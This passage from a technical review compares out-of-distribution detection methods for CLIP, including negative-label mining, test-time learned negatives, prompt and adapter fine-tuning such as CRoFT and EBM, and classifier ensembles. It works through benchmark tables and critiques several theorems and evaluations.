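The distance rule is meant to stop images of known classes from matching negative labels. If "puppy" were a negative label, the detector would reject many dogs. Grouping limits the effect of accidental matches, because a boxer photo that matches one negative label loses score in only one of the 100 groups. If the image's similarity to all labels drops equally, the drop still cancels within each group.

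With ImageNet as the known data and plants, scenes and textures as the unseen data, NegLabel reached an average AUROC of 94.21% using 10,000 mined words as negative labels, compared with 90.82% for MCM. Randomly chosen negative labels gave 92.01%, so a little over a third of the gain came from having any negative labels at all. NegLabel did worse with 1,000 mined words (91.60%) and with 50,000 (92.70%).

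Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why more negative labels help. Suppose each of $M$ negative labels independently matches a known image with probability $p_1$ and an unseen image with a higher probability $p_2$. The expected difference in the number of matches is $M(p_2 - p_1)$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{M}$, so more labels should always help. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, point out that Jiang's method takes the most distant words first, so each further batch lies closer to the known classes and $p_1$ rises towards $p_2$. Their version of the model predicts that performance first improves and then declines, which matches the measurements.

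The distance rule would almost certainly exclude "wolf", the one label needed to detect a wolf, because it is close to every label on a list of dog breeds. The rule could also add style words such as "drawing", which is far from any breed. If a sketched boxer matched "drawing" at 0.27, the energy difference would be about −1 and the detector would probably reject the sketch. A common offset can't cancel that change, because it affects only one side of the comparison.

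### Other sources of negative labels

Chen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries don't reliably improve detection, because the extra words are mostly rare ones that CLIP doesn't recognise or synonyms that match the same images as words already in use. Their method, CSP, instead forms labels by combining an adjective with one of 14 broad categories, as in "white creature" or "communal place". Such a label can match an image whose own class name is missing. The largest gain was on textures, where FPR95 fell from 43.56% to 25.52%.

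EOE (2024) prompts a large language model to name classes that might appear, either broad alternatives or fine-grained ones that look like the known classes. CLIPN uses an extra text encoder, trained on negated prompts, to give each known class a second text vector that represents its absence, so it adds no class names. AdaNeg (2024) adapts during use by storing the features of test images that probably belong to unseen classes and treating them as further negatives.

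The table gives results for these methods with CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same plants, scenes and textures.

| Method | Source of the negatives | AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | none | 90.82 / 43.93 |
| EOE | names from a language model | 92.96 / 30.09 |
| CLIPN | a trained "no" text encoder | 93.10 / 31.10 |
| NegLabel | distant dictionary words | 94.21 / 25.40 |
| CSP | dictionary words and made-up phrases | 95.76 / 17.51 |
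| AdaNeg | test images | 96.66 / 18.92 |

This benchmark does not reliably measure small differences between detectors. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of Places, one of its two scene sets, overlaps in meaning with ImageNet. A detector may be right to accept such images, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

### ClusterMine: taking the known labels from images

All of these methods start from the user's list of known classes. ClusterMine, which Adaloglou and colleagues developed, starts from a collection of unlabelled images of the known classes and finds the names itself:

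1. Group the images by their CLIP image vectors into more clusters than there are likely to be classes. For ImageNet the researchers used 4,000.
2. For each image, find the best-matching word among about 79,000 WordNet nouns and adjectives.
3. Let the images in each cluster vote, and give the cluster the most common word. Several clusters may end up with the same name.
4. Use the winning names as the known labels and all other words in the dictionary as negative labels, and compute $S$ as before.

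The vote removes words that fit one image by accident but not its neighbours. A simpler variant, PosMine, skips the clustering and accepts any word that is the best match for at least 100 images. It did almost as well on ImageNet, but its results depend more on the chosen cut-off.

The method got about 1,500 names from the 4,000 clusters, including 76% of ImageNet's real class names. Roughly half of the mined names are therefore not on ImageNet's list. The reference images, rather than a list, now define the known classes. A user who wants the system to output one of a fixed set of names still needs the list for classification.

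With the large ViT-H model and ordinary ImageNet photos, ClusterMine averaged an AUROC of 94.56% and an FPR95 of 25.26% over six sets of unseen classes, compared with 92.46% and 35.22% for MCM. Scoring ImageNet's real names against negative labels raised the AUROC by 0.62 points to 93.08%, and replacing the real names with the mined ones added the other 1.48 points. Adding the 500 dictionary words closest to the real names lowered the AUROC to 92.88%, so the gain from mined names doesn't come simply from having more known labels.

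One possible reason is that ImageNet's photos often show things that its class names don't mention, and the mined names cover some of them. The choice of dictionary also matters. A list of about 270,000 words that contained fewer of ImageNet's class names gave an AUROC of 92.90%, and adding the missing names raised it to 94.10%.

The covariate-shift test uses the same six unseen sets but replaces the ordinary photos with shifted images of known classes. The NegLabel column uses 40,000 negative labels because the usual 10,000 did worse with this model. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

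| Known images | MCM | NegLabel | ClusterMine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 92.46 / 35.22 | 92.27 / 40.43 | 94.56 / 24.23 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photos) | 89.31 / 48.97 | 90.49 / 45.38 | 92.70 / 31.87 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 89.13 / 55.74 | 93.06 / 40.29 | 92.47 / 30.94 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 83.66 / 68.28 | 91.70 / 41.42 | 90.78 / 37.50 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 76.24 / 89.99 | 86.33 / 54.87 | 88.94 / 49.21 |
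| ImageNet-A (misleading photos) | 72.20 / 76.80 | 84.43 / 56.32 | 86.76 / 42.57 |

The paper reports different FPR95 figures in two places for ClusterMine (25.26% and 24.23%) and for NegLabel with 40,000 labels (35.31% and 40.43%) on ordinary photos. Gaps of a few points in FPR95 between these two methods therefore mean little. The average AUROC figures are consistent, and they fall by 20 points for MCM from ordinary photos to ImageNet-A, but by about eight for NegLabel and ClusterMine.

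A common drop in similarity cancels in all three scores, so it can't explain why MCM loses so much more. The difference probably comes from the numerator. CLIP probably places many ImageNet-A images between several known classes, which lowers their score under MCM but not under a score that adds the known labels together. A detector that adds the labels together will therefore accept many ImageNet-A images that the classifier then misnames.

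On sketches and renditions, NegLabel had the higher AUROC and ClusterMine had the lower FPR95. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute NegLabel's advantage to knowing the real class names, because restricting the negative labels to distant words did not produce that advantage. NegLabel's good result on sketches suggests that negative labels like "drawing" do little harm on average, at least when there are so many others. All these tests set the FPR95 threshold on the shifted images, so the figures don't show how many sketches would pass a threshold set on ordinary photos.

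On ordinary photos, ClusterMine had a higher AUROC than both MCM and NegLabel with all 12 CLIP models tested, which differ in size and training data. The covariate-shift tests used only ViT-H, so they don't show whether a smaller model would be as robust.

ClusterMine's results were mixed with ViT-B, a much smaller model than ViT-H. On unseen classes closely related to the known ones, its AUROC was 80.3%, compared with 76.7% for AdaNeg. On more distant classes, it reached only 89.6%, compared with 96.4% for AdaNeg. It was weak on textures, at 79.97%, but with ViT-H it reached 93.45% on a subset of the same textures.

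### Why NegLabel trails MCM in some tests

Jiang and colleagues report that NegLabel withstands covariate shift much better than MCM. The ViT-H results, which come from another model and mostly different unseen classes, support this. But in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found a lower AUROC for NegLabel (72.15%) than for MCM (74.32%) on their ImageNet-X benchmark. ImageNet-X divides ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unseen ones so that closely related classes are separated. For example, "dalmatian" is known and "Great Pyrenees" is unseen.

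Part of the conflict disappears when we separate how well a score performs from how much it loses under covariate shift. When Noda and colleagues added shifted images, NegLabel fell by 3.65 points to 68.50% and MCM by 5.49 points to 68.83%. NegLabel was more robust, as its developers had reported, but it started from a lower level on ordinary photos, which still needs explaining.

Model size can't be the reason on ImageNet-X, because both papers used ViT-B/16, but it may well matter elsewhere. Averaging the separate ViT-H results for plants, the two scene sets and textures gives 93.43% for MCM, compared with 91.58% for NegLabel with 10,000 words and 92.93% with 40,000. With ViT-B/16, NegLabel scores higher than MCM. The reversal isn't purely an effect of size, because Adaloglou and colleagues also changed the temperature, the prompts and the grouping.

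Closely related unseen classes alone don't explain the result either. Noda and colleagues measured 70.44% for NegLabel and 63.72% for MCM with the same model on two other sets of hard unseen classes, SSB-hard and NINCO.

The choice of negative labels is the most likely cause. Noda and colleagues reused a set from earlier work, presumably the one mined for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If so, the mining excluded words close to "Great Pyrenees" as well as words close to "dalmatian", even though "Great Pyrenees" was an unseen class in this test and needed a negative label close to it. Mining again with only the 500 known labels would be a fairer test, but it might not help much, because a word close to one dog breed is usually close to the others.

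EOE's result on the same benchmark fits this explanation. Using fine-grained labels from a language model, EOE reached 77.07%, ahead of both NegLabel and MCM, so added labels can help detect unseen classes that resemble the known ones if the labels also resemble the known classes. Zhu and colleagues' main test also splits ImageNet into known and unseen classes, and methods that add labels trailed ΔEnergy there too.

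Even on small splits of ImageNet, NegLabel's advantage may be smaller than first reported. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and ten others as unseen, Jiang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 90.19% for NegLabel and 87.20% for MCM. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with NegLabel's released settings and got 87.93%.

A large set of dictionary words is a good default when the unseen classes are varied and distant from the known ones, and it works well under covariate shift. If the known classes have obvious lookalikes, adding those labels by hand works better, such as adding "wolf", "fox" and "coyote" to a list of dog breeds.

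### Learning negatives during use

Nobody can list every lookalike in advance, so *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) learns negatives from incoming images. It starts with 2,000 dictionary words and 16 labelled images per known class, and uses the average image vector of each class as that class's prototype.

When a test image scores below 0.3, TINS assumes that it may show an unseen class and learns a made-up word for it. CLIP stays frozen while the method adjusts the vector of a placeholder word in "a photo of …" until the resulting text vector $t$ fits the image vector $v$. Over $C$ known classes with prototypes $\mu_c$, it minimises

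$$1 - \cos(t, v) + \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(1 + \cos(t, \mu_c)\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.3$. The first part pulls the new label towards the image, and the sum pushes it away from the known classes. The method discards a label if it fits any prototype at least as well as that class's own name does. It then rescores the image with the new label included and keeps up to 2,000 learned labels for later images.

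The sum is there because some images that score below 0.3 show known classes. A label learned from such an image would make the detector reject others like it. The TINS paper calls this "hard ID contamination". Scores can also drift, because every added label increases $\Sigma_{neg}$ and so lowers the scores of known images too. TINS therefore averages the negative terms within five groups instead of adding them.

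On plants, scenes and textures, TINS lowered the average FPR95 to 6.72%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel. Without its safeguards, FPR95 was 44.32%, worse than with NegLabel's fixed words. Most of the improvement came from averaging in groups and shuffling the labels between them, which lowered FPR95 to 9.87%. Pushing labels away from the prototypes lowered it further, to 6.68%. This last drop is the most direct measure here of how much contamination raises FPR95 on ordinary photos.

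Covariate shift could make contamination much worse. Suppose a sketch of a boxer scores below 0.3 and the method learns a label from it that fits boxer sketches in general. If the next sketch matches this label at 0.30, its energy difference is about −4 and its score is about 0.02, ignoring the grouping, so the method learns from that sketch too. A boxer photo that matches the new label at only 0.24 still scores above 0.99, so a test on ordinary photos would not reveal the problem.

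The safeguard may not prevent this. If the prototypes come from photos, a label can be far from all of them because it describes a style, such as the look of a pencil sketch. TINS also favors the learned labels that are farthest from the prototypes. AdaNeg may be at least as vulnerable to this problem, because it directly stores image features, which carry style as well as content.

Yang and colleagues test shifted images, but their setup does not measure this risk. They use sketches, renditions or ImageNet-V2 photos as the entire known set and build the prototypes from four images per class of that same set. When the test uses sketches, the prototypes are therefore already based on sketches. In that setting TINS reached an AUROC of 99.56% on sketches, higher than its 98.51% on ordinary ImageNet photos, so the test includes hardly any shift for the method to handle.

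Another of their experiments is more concerning. FPR95 was 2.47% when the stream had equal numbers of ImageNet photos and unseen scenes, but 12.22% when it had 50 known images for every unseen one, which is closer to most real uses. More known images mean more chances to learn a wrong label, but they also leave a smaller proportion of unseen images to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

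To measure the risk, researchers would need to build prototypes from ordinary photos, run the detector on a stream that mixes photos, sketches and unseen classes, and count how many sketches it accepts before and after it adapts. The TINS experiments don't include such a test, and neither does the comparison with AdaNeg by Adaloglou and colleagues. Until someone runs one, a fixed set of negative labels is the safer choice where sketches or images from new cameras are likely.

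## Fine-tuning for accuracy under covariate shift and detection of unseen classes

CLIP misclassifies some sketches of known classes, and even a perfect detector of unseen classes would not correct these errors. Fine-tuning on a small labelled set can correct some of them, but it also changes the similarities used to compute the detector's score. This can make unseen classes easier or harder to reject.

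### Why the two aims can conflict

To name sketches correctly, a model needs image vectors that are nearly the same for a photo and a drawing of the same object. It can get them by ignoring details that drawings leave out, such as colour and fur texture. But those details may be most of what separates a wolf from a husky, so a model that ignores them will match the wolf with "husky" more closely than before.

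Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Its loss, the cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the $N$ labelled images, where $y$ is an image's correct class. It falls when an image matches its own class better than the other listed classes. The training set has no wolves, so the loss doesn't depend on where wolf images end up.

*CRoFT* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports this conflict with Tip-Adapter-F but not with CoOp in Setup-I, which treats 40% of ImageNet's classes as known. Tip-Adapter-F trains a small module on top of CLIP's frozen features. Increasing its training data from one labelled photo per class to 32 raised accuracy on covariate-shifted images from 61.9% to 62.8% but lowered the AUROC of the energy score from 76.3% to 68.1%. With CoOp, which learns only part of the text prompt, the same increase raised accuracy from 60.5% to 61.5%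 and AUROC from 76.7% to 79.1%.

### SCONE: an energy margin learned from deployment data

Conversely, training a detector can reduce accuracy. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) found this in ordinary classifiers trained with WOODS, a method that learns from unlabelled images collected in deployment. WOODS trains the network to reject as many of these images as possible while still accepting nearly all the labelled ones. If the unlabelled images include covariate-shifted examples of known classes, training pushes the network to reject those too by lowering all their logits, which makes the predictions nearly uniform and often wrong.

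In a test with MNIST digits, the unlabelled data contained 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing, which served as the unseen classes. WOODS classified 97.88% of ordinary digits correctly but only 88.10% of corrupted ones.

SCONE, the method that Bai and colleagues propose, adds a margin. The detector rejects an image if its energy is above zero. For unlabelled images $\tilde{x}_i$ and labelled ones $x_j$, the training problem is

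$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{E(\tilde{x}_i) \le 0\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{E(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le \alpha$$

with a further limit on the classification error. Here $\alpha$ is a small tolerated share and $\eta$ is a negative number. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives WOODS. With a negative $\eta$, it's no longer enough for a labelled image to fall just on the accepted side of the boundary. Its energy must be well below zero, which also lowers the energy of corrupted digits that lie close to it.

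In the MNIST test, SCONE raised accuracy on corrupted digits to 96.51% and lowered FPR95 from 0.194% to 0.017%. On a covariate-shifted version of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 52.76% to 84.69%.

Bai and colleagues explain the gain in accuracy with a two-class model. Its logits are $f/2$ and $-f/2$, so the sign of $f$ decides the class and the energy is $-\log(e^{f/2} + e^{-f/2})$. They assume that each shifted image lies within a distance $\delta$ of an ordinary image of the same class, and that $f$ changes by at most $L\delta$ over this distance. A large enough margin makes $|f|$ exceed $L\delta$ on every labelled image, so its shifted counterpart must get the same label.

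The argument doesn't depend on the nearby image belonging to a known class, so a wolf within $\delta$ of a husky would keep the husky's label just as reliably. The model also gives no information about detection, because with these logits the energy is never above $-\log 2$, so the detector would accept every image. SCONE learns to reject unseen classes from the unlabelled collection, which has to contain them. The fine-tuning methods for CLIP below use no such collection and train only on labelled images of known classes.

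### Prompt tuning, from CoOp to GalLoP

Most of these methods freeze CLIP's encoders and replace the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. They differ mainly in the loss.

| Method | What it learns | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | vectors shared by all images | cross-entropy |
| CoCoOp | vectors that a small network adjusts for each image | cross-entropy |
| LoCoOp | the same vectors as CoOp | cross-entropy, minus a multiple of the prediction entropy on background regions |
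| NegPrompt | negative prompts, after training the ordinary ones | a term that separates them from known images, and two terms for their distances from the ordinary prompts and from one another |
| GalLoP | several prompts for the whole image and several for image regions | cross-entropy for both kinds |

CoOp and CoCoOp train prompts for accuracy. LoCoOp also trains them for detection, using parts of the training photos as stand-ins for unseen classes. If the correct class isn't among the $K$ best matches for an image region, LoCoOp treats the region as background and trains the prompt so that the model's prediction there is spread evenly over the known classes. In a photo of a boxer dog on a lawn, the grass would be such a region. This teaches the model to be unsure about grass, but not necessarily about an unseen class such as wolves.

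NegPrompt learns its negative labels from the known classes instead of taking them from a dictionary. GalLoP is designed to improve both accuracy and detection, but it needs much more compute than CoOp. In a timing test by Zhu and colleagues, GalLoP took 140 minutes on four graphics cards, while CoOp took 18 minutes on one.

### CRoFT: flattening the energy

CRoFT, by most of the researchers who later developed ΔEnergy, trains small linear adapters after CLIP's two encoders. It adds a penalty on the gradient of the energy. With $z_i$ for the adapted image vector, $v_j$ for the adapted text vectors and $\theta$ for the adapter weights, the penalty is

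$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_i \cdot v_j} \Big\rVert^2$$

CRoFT's gradient penalty is meant to minimise the energy of known images, but a zero gradient only means that small changes in the adapters no longer affect the energy, which is also true at a maximum. The penalty still did better than minimising the energy directly, with an FPR95 of 55.19% compared with 69.12% at 32 photos per class.

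Judging by its formula, the penalty may also help by shrinking the part that the prompts share. For the image adapter, the gradient's length is proportional to that of $\sum_j p_j v_j$, the average of the text vectors weighted by the predicted probabilities. The formula has no temperature, so if the code follows it, the probabilities are nearly equal and the weighted average is close to the plain average, which is the shared part. This part affects energy but not MCM, so shrinking it would mainly help energy.

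CRoFT also generates artificial covariate shift. A linear generator $g$ turns each image vector into one that points as far away from the original as possible while the classifier still gets it right. The adapters then learn to classify the generated vectors and to bring them back towards the originals. With $\mathcal{L}_c$ for this part, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda_2\big(\mathcal{L}_e(z) + \mathcal{L}_e(g(z))\big)$$

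The artificial shift seems to matter more for detection than the energy penalty does. On PACS with the ViT-B/16 model, removing $\mathcal{L}_c$ lowered AUROC from 94.25% to 90.43%, while removing $\mathcal{L}_e$ lowered it only to 93.63%. On VLCS, AUROC was 88.79% for the full method, 86.50% without $\mathcal{L}_c$ and 88.31% without $\mathcal{L}_e$. Both parts helped accuracy on VLCS, which dropped from 80.21% to about 78% when either was removed.

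### EBM: training on masked image vectors

The ΔEnergy paper includes a training method called EBM, for ΔEnergy-based bound maximisation. It learns prompt vectors as CoOp does and adds a term that compares each image vector with a masked copy. For each training image:

1. Find the text vector that best matches the image vector, and multiply the two element by element. The products add up to the cosine similarity, so each one shows how much its element contributes to the match.
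2. Keep the proportion $p$ of elements with the largest products and set the rest of the image vector to zero. Zhu and colleagues tried values of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6.
3. Recompute all K similarities with the masked vector and calculate their energy, $E_2$. The original energy is $E_0$.
4. Adjust the prompt vectors to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{EBM} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_0 \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[E_2(x_i) - E_0(x_i)\big]\right)$$

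The EBM mask keeps the elements that support the best match and drops those that contribute little or count against it. This is roughly the opposite of ΔEnergy, which removes the best match.

#### The sign of the energy difference

Masking usually strengthens the match and lowers the energy. For example, if an image vector had only six elements, and their products with the text vector for "boxer" were 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.01, −0.06 and −0.10, the similarity would be their sum, 0.30. Masking the elements with the three lowest products would raise it to 0.45.

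The match rises whenever the dropped products add up to less than zero. CLIP ViT-B/16 vectors have 512 elements each. A rough calculation that treats the elements as normally distributed suggests that about 40% of the products are negative at a similarity of 0.30. Keeping the top half would then drop nearly all the negative products and a few small positive ones. $E_2 - E_0$ is therefore probably negative before training starts, and training makes it more negative.

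The extra term's influence depends on the temperature $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.01$, a rise in the best match from 0.30 to 0.45 makes the difference about −15, and $e^{-15}$ is about 0.0000003, so the term would have practically no influence next to the cross-entropy. At $\tau = 1$, the difference would be close to zero and its exponential close to 1, so the term would matter. It isn't clear which applies, because the formula for $E_2$ includes the temperature in the main text but not in the proof.

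#### The lower bound on ΔEnergy

The name EBM comes from a theorem stating that, under a certain condition, the average ΔEnergy over the training images with $c = 1$ is at least $-(E_2 - E_0)$. If this were true, lowering $E_2 - E_0$ would guarantee a higher ΔEnergy for known classes.

ΔEnergy with $c = 1$ can't be negative when the best similarity is positive, because setting that similarity to zero reduces the sum of exponentials. The bound is therefore informative only when $E_2$ is below $E_0$. As just shown, this is probably the usual case, but the theorem can fail there.

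The boxer photo from the earlier example has a ΔEnergy of 4.95 with $c = 1$. If masking raises its best match from 0.30 to 0.45, $-(E_2 - E_0)$ is about 15, so the bound would claim that 4.95 is at least 15. The photo nevertheless meets the theorem's condition, which is

$$e^{s_{(1)}/\tau} - 1 \ \ge\ (e^{\varepsilon_E} - 1)\,e^{-E_2}$$

for a single image, where $\varepsilon_E$ is any upper limit on $E_2 - E_0$. Zero is such a limit here, and it makes the right-hand side zero.

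The mistake in the proof is a reversed sign. The premise gives an upper bound on $Z_0 - Z_2$, where $Z_0$ and $Z_2$ are the sums of exponentials before and after masking, but the argument requires an upper bound on $Z_2 - Z_0$. Requiring $Z_2 - Z_0 \le e^{s_{(1)}/\tau} - 1$ instead would repair the proof. But $Z_2$ would then be less than twice $Z_0$, so the bound could never guarantee a ΔEnergy above $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For a confidently classified image at $\tau = 0.01$, the repaired version applies only if masking raises the best match's similarity by no more than about 0.007.

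EBM could still increase ΔEnergy, but the cross-entropy loss alone also increases it by making the model more confident in the correct class. Neither term uses images of unseen classes, so detection improves only if their scores rise less than those of known classes.

#### The curvature theorem

A second theorem connects EBM with accuracy under covariate shift through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the classification loss with respect to the prompt vectors. The Hessian describes how quickly the loss rises as the prompts move away from a minimum. Earlier research found that models tend to generalise better when this matrix is similar for different kinds of images. According to the theorem, EBM makes it similar for original and masked image vectors.

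Let $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta E}$ be the average of $E_2 - E_0$, and let $S_i$ and $S_i'$ be the similarity of image $i$ to its correct class before and after masking. The difference between the two Hessians is

$$H - H' = \nabla^2 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta E} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla^2 (S_i - S_i')$$

The sum on the right is small if masking moves the image vector only a short distance, which the theorem assumes. The other term, $\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta E}$, is the curvature of the masking loss. At a stationary point the gradient of this loss is zero, but its curvature can have any size, so the result also needs the curvature to be small there. CRoFT's theorem has the same problem and lists small curvature among its conditions. In addition, training minimises the whole objective, so it can stop at a point where the gradients of the cross-entropy and masking terms cancel but the gradient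 of $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta E}$ isn't zero.

Masking about half the elements of the image vector doesn't fit the assumption of a short distance very well. The vector has length 1. If the dropped elements carry half of its squared length, masking moves it by 0.71, the distance between two image vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.75. Even if they carry a tenth, the vector moves by 0.32. The bound grows in proportion to this distance, so it allows large differences between the Hessians.

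A masked vector probably doesn't resemble a sketch, either. Masking strengthens the match with the best-matching class by removing the evidence against it, whereas a change of style would more often weaken the match. The elements removed also depend on the class, while blur or pencil lines affect images of every class. Zhu and colleagues support the masking with heat maps in which CLIP still attends to the main object after they remove the elements with negative products. That suggests masking preserves the object's identity, but it doesn't show that the result resembles a photo from a new camera.

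To generalize from masked vectors to real shifts, the paper assumes that the vectors of shifted images lie close to those of ordinary images. SCONE and CRoFT rely on similar assumptions. However, the CRoFT paper reports a noticeable gap between CLIP's vectors for shifted and ordinary images, and cites it as one reason the problem is hard.

### Results on ImageNet

The theorems therefore support EBM only weakly, and the case for it depends on experiments. In Setup-I, each method trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 photos per known class. The last column compares covariate-shifted images of known classes with images of unseen classes. The rows without training repeat the earlier zero-shot results.

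| Training | Score | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, shifted | AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | MCM | – | – | 75.66 / 70.30 |
| none | ΔEnergy | – | – | 78.68 / 67.16 |
| CoOp | MCM | 82.11 | 61.36 | 72.94 / 73.15 |
| CoCoOp | MCM | 81.59 | 62.58 | 76.38 / 70.30 |
| CRoFT | MCM | 82.03 | 62.83 | 76.30 / 69.78 |
| LoCoOp | GL-MCM | 82.14 | 61.18 | 70.03 / 74.33 |
| NegPrompt | GL-MCM | 81.46 | 60.39 | 60.86 / 86.66 |
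| GalLoP | GL-MCM | 84.51 | 61.75 | 56.97 / 91.17 |
| EBM | ΔEnergy | 81.52 | 63.28 | 81.90 / 65.90 |

EBM has the best detection results and the highest accuracy on shifted images, though its accuracy there is only 0.45 points above CRoFT's. On ordinary photos, EBM's accuracy is half a point lower than CRoFT's and three points lower than GalLoP's.

EBM's lead in detection is harder to interpret because the methods use different scores. Its AUROC is 5.5 points above that of CoCoOp, the best of the other trained methods. But ΔEnergy was already 3.0 points ahead of MCM before any training, so the choice of score could account for more than half of the gap. Results for EBM with MCM, or for CoCoOp with ΔEnergy, would show how much the score contributes, but the paper reports neither for Setup-I.

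EBM improves AUROC by 3.2 points and FPR95 by 1.3 points over zero-shot ΔEnergy. The reported spread over three runs is 1.9 points for EBM's AUROC and 1.7 for its FPR95, so the evidence for a gain in FPR95 is weak.

The claimed 10% to 25% gain in AUROC matches EBM's lead over LoCoOp (11.9 points), NegPrompt (21.0) and GalLoP (24.9). All three use GL-MCM, which adds the best match found in any region of the image to the usual MCM score. GalLoP's AUROC of 56.97% is barely better than chance, although it averages 93.20% on plants, scenes and textures when all ImageNet classes are known, which is higher than MCM's average. This is possibly because a photo of an unseen ImageNet class often has some region that resembles one of the 400 known classes. The paper doesn't report these methods on ordinary photos in Setup-I, so it's unclear whether the covariate shift or the closely related unseen classes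 lowered their AUROC.

CoOp shows the conflict most clearly because the comparison uses MCM both with and without training. Its AUROC was 2.7 points lower than untrained CLIP's. Its accuracy on shifted images was about three points above the 58.4% that the CRoFT paper measured for untrained CLIP on its own random split of the classes.

CRoFT's original 2024 paper reports much better detection than the table does, with an AUROC of 87.2% and an FPR95 of 52.0% at almost the same accuracy. That paper used a different score, energy, and probably different test images. Its text and table caption are inconsistent about whether all the known images are shifted. Its AUROC for untrained CLIP with energy, 75.6%, is close to the ΔEnergy paper's figure for ordinary photos and well above that paper's figure for shifted ones. The 87.2% therefore probably describes mostly ordinary photos and should not be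 compared with EBM's 81.90%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adding the EBM term to CoOp raised average accuracy on shifted and relabelled versions of ImageNet from 55.12% to 56.10%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photos from 71.86% to 71.70%. Because only the loss changes in this comparison, it is better evidence than the lead over CRoFT that the term helps accuracy.

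### Separating the training from the score

The tests on PACS and VLCS (Setup-II) do include EBM with both scores. Their training data are also more varied than in Setup-I, which uses only ordinary photos. For each test style or source, the methods train on the other three, so the model has already seen each class in several forms.

The average FPR95 over the six combinations of known and unseen data was:

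| Training | MCM | ΔEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.2 | 25.5 |
| CoOp | 24.0 | – |
| EBM | 22.2 | 21.0 |

Here, training affects FPR95 more than the choice of score does. EBM lowers FPR95 by 5.0 points with MCM and 4.5 with ΔEnergy, while switching from MCM to ΔEnergy lowers it by 1.7 points without training and 1.2 with it. But CoOp achieves 3.2 of the 5.0 points with cross-entropy alone, so the masking term accounts for at most the remaining 1.8. The paper doesn't report how much the average FPR95 varies between runs.

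The average also hides a difference between the datasets. On PACS, where CLIP was already very good, EBM slightly raised the average FPR95, from 7.1% to 7.9% with MCM. On VLCS, EBM lowered the average FPR95 from 47.3% to 36.5%. Most of that gain came from textures, where FPR95 fell from 55.1% to 32.6%. Against Caltech101's assorted objects, FPR95 improved by about six points but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 86.5%, so EBM isn't clearly better at rejecting objects.

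EBM raised accuracy over untrained CLIP from 96.1% to 97.2% on PACS and from 75.1% to 81.7% on VLCS. The VLCS baseline may be an error, because the CRoFT paper gives 76.3% for the same model and 75.1% for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Even with the higher baseline, EBM gains 5.4 points. GalLoP reached 81.3% on VLCS, within the spread of EBM's result, and CRoFT reached 97.3% on PACS.

How well CRoFT compares with other methods depends heavily on the detection score. Zhu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 56.5% for CRoFT with MCM. In 2024, the CRoFT paper reported 40.0% for the same model and datasets, taking the better of energy and the distance to the nearest training image. That was better than the best ViT-B/16 baseline, which got 51.9% using the same two scores, but worse than untrained CLIP with MCM, which gets 27.2%. Evaluations of fine-tuning methods should include untrained CLIP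 with a softmax score, because a fine-tuned model can beat every other baseline and still detect unseen classes less well than the model it started from.

### Combining classifiers instead

The EBM comparison leaves out InfoBound, which many of the same researchers published in 2025 and which pursues both aims through information-theoretic bounds. *COOkeD*, also from 2025, takes a different route and leaves CLIP's encoders and prompts alone. It combines three classifiers:

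- CLIP with the class names as prompts
- a linear classifier trained on CLIP's frozen image vectors
- an ordinary network, such as a ResNet, trained on the known classes

Each classifier turns an image into K probabilities, and the method averages them:

$$p_{ens}(j \mid x) = \frac{1}{3}\big(p_{CLIP}(j \mid x) + p_{linear}(j \mid x) + p_{network}(j \mid x)\big)$$

The method predicts the class with the highest average. The detector uses either that highest average or the entropy of all K averages as its score. Labelled data affect only the linear classifier and the network, so training can't damage what CLIP already does well. The drawback is having to run a second network on every image.

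Averaging helps with the wolf if the classifiers make different mistakes, because the average falls when they disagree. Suppose that for the wolf, CLIP gives "husky" a probability of 0.997, the linear classifier gives it 0.70, and the network gives it 0.10 because it scores another breed higher. The average is 0.60. For a sketched boxer, the probabilities of "boxer" might be 0.98, 0.90 and 0.20, because the network is inaccurate on sketches, and the average is 0.69. The boxer now scores higher than the wolf, as it should, whereas CLIP alone scores the wolf higher. But if the network also classifies the wolf as a husky, with a probability of 0.60, the wolf's average rises to 0.77 and it again scores higher than the boxer.

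Covariate shift is also a common cause of disagreement between the classifiers. The researchers observed that both trained classifiers are sensitive to it, so equal weights lower the score of many sketches that CLIP would have named correctly. They tested their method on the full-spectrum benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5 and reported better robustness than methods that use a single classifier. The ensemble seems best suited to failure detection, since disagreement is a reason to doubt the predicted name whether the image shows an unseen class or a badly drawn example of a known one.

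## Benchmarks that vary the two shifts separately

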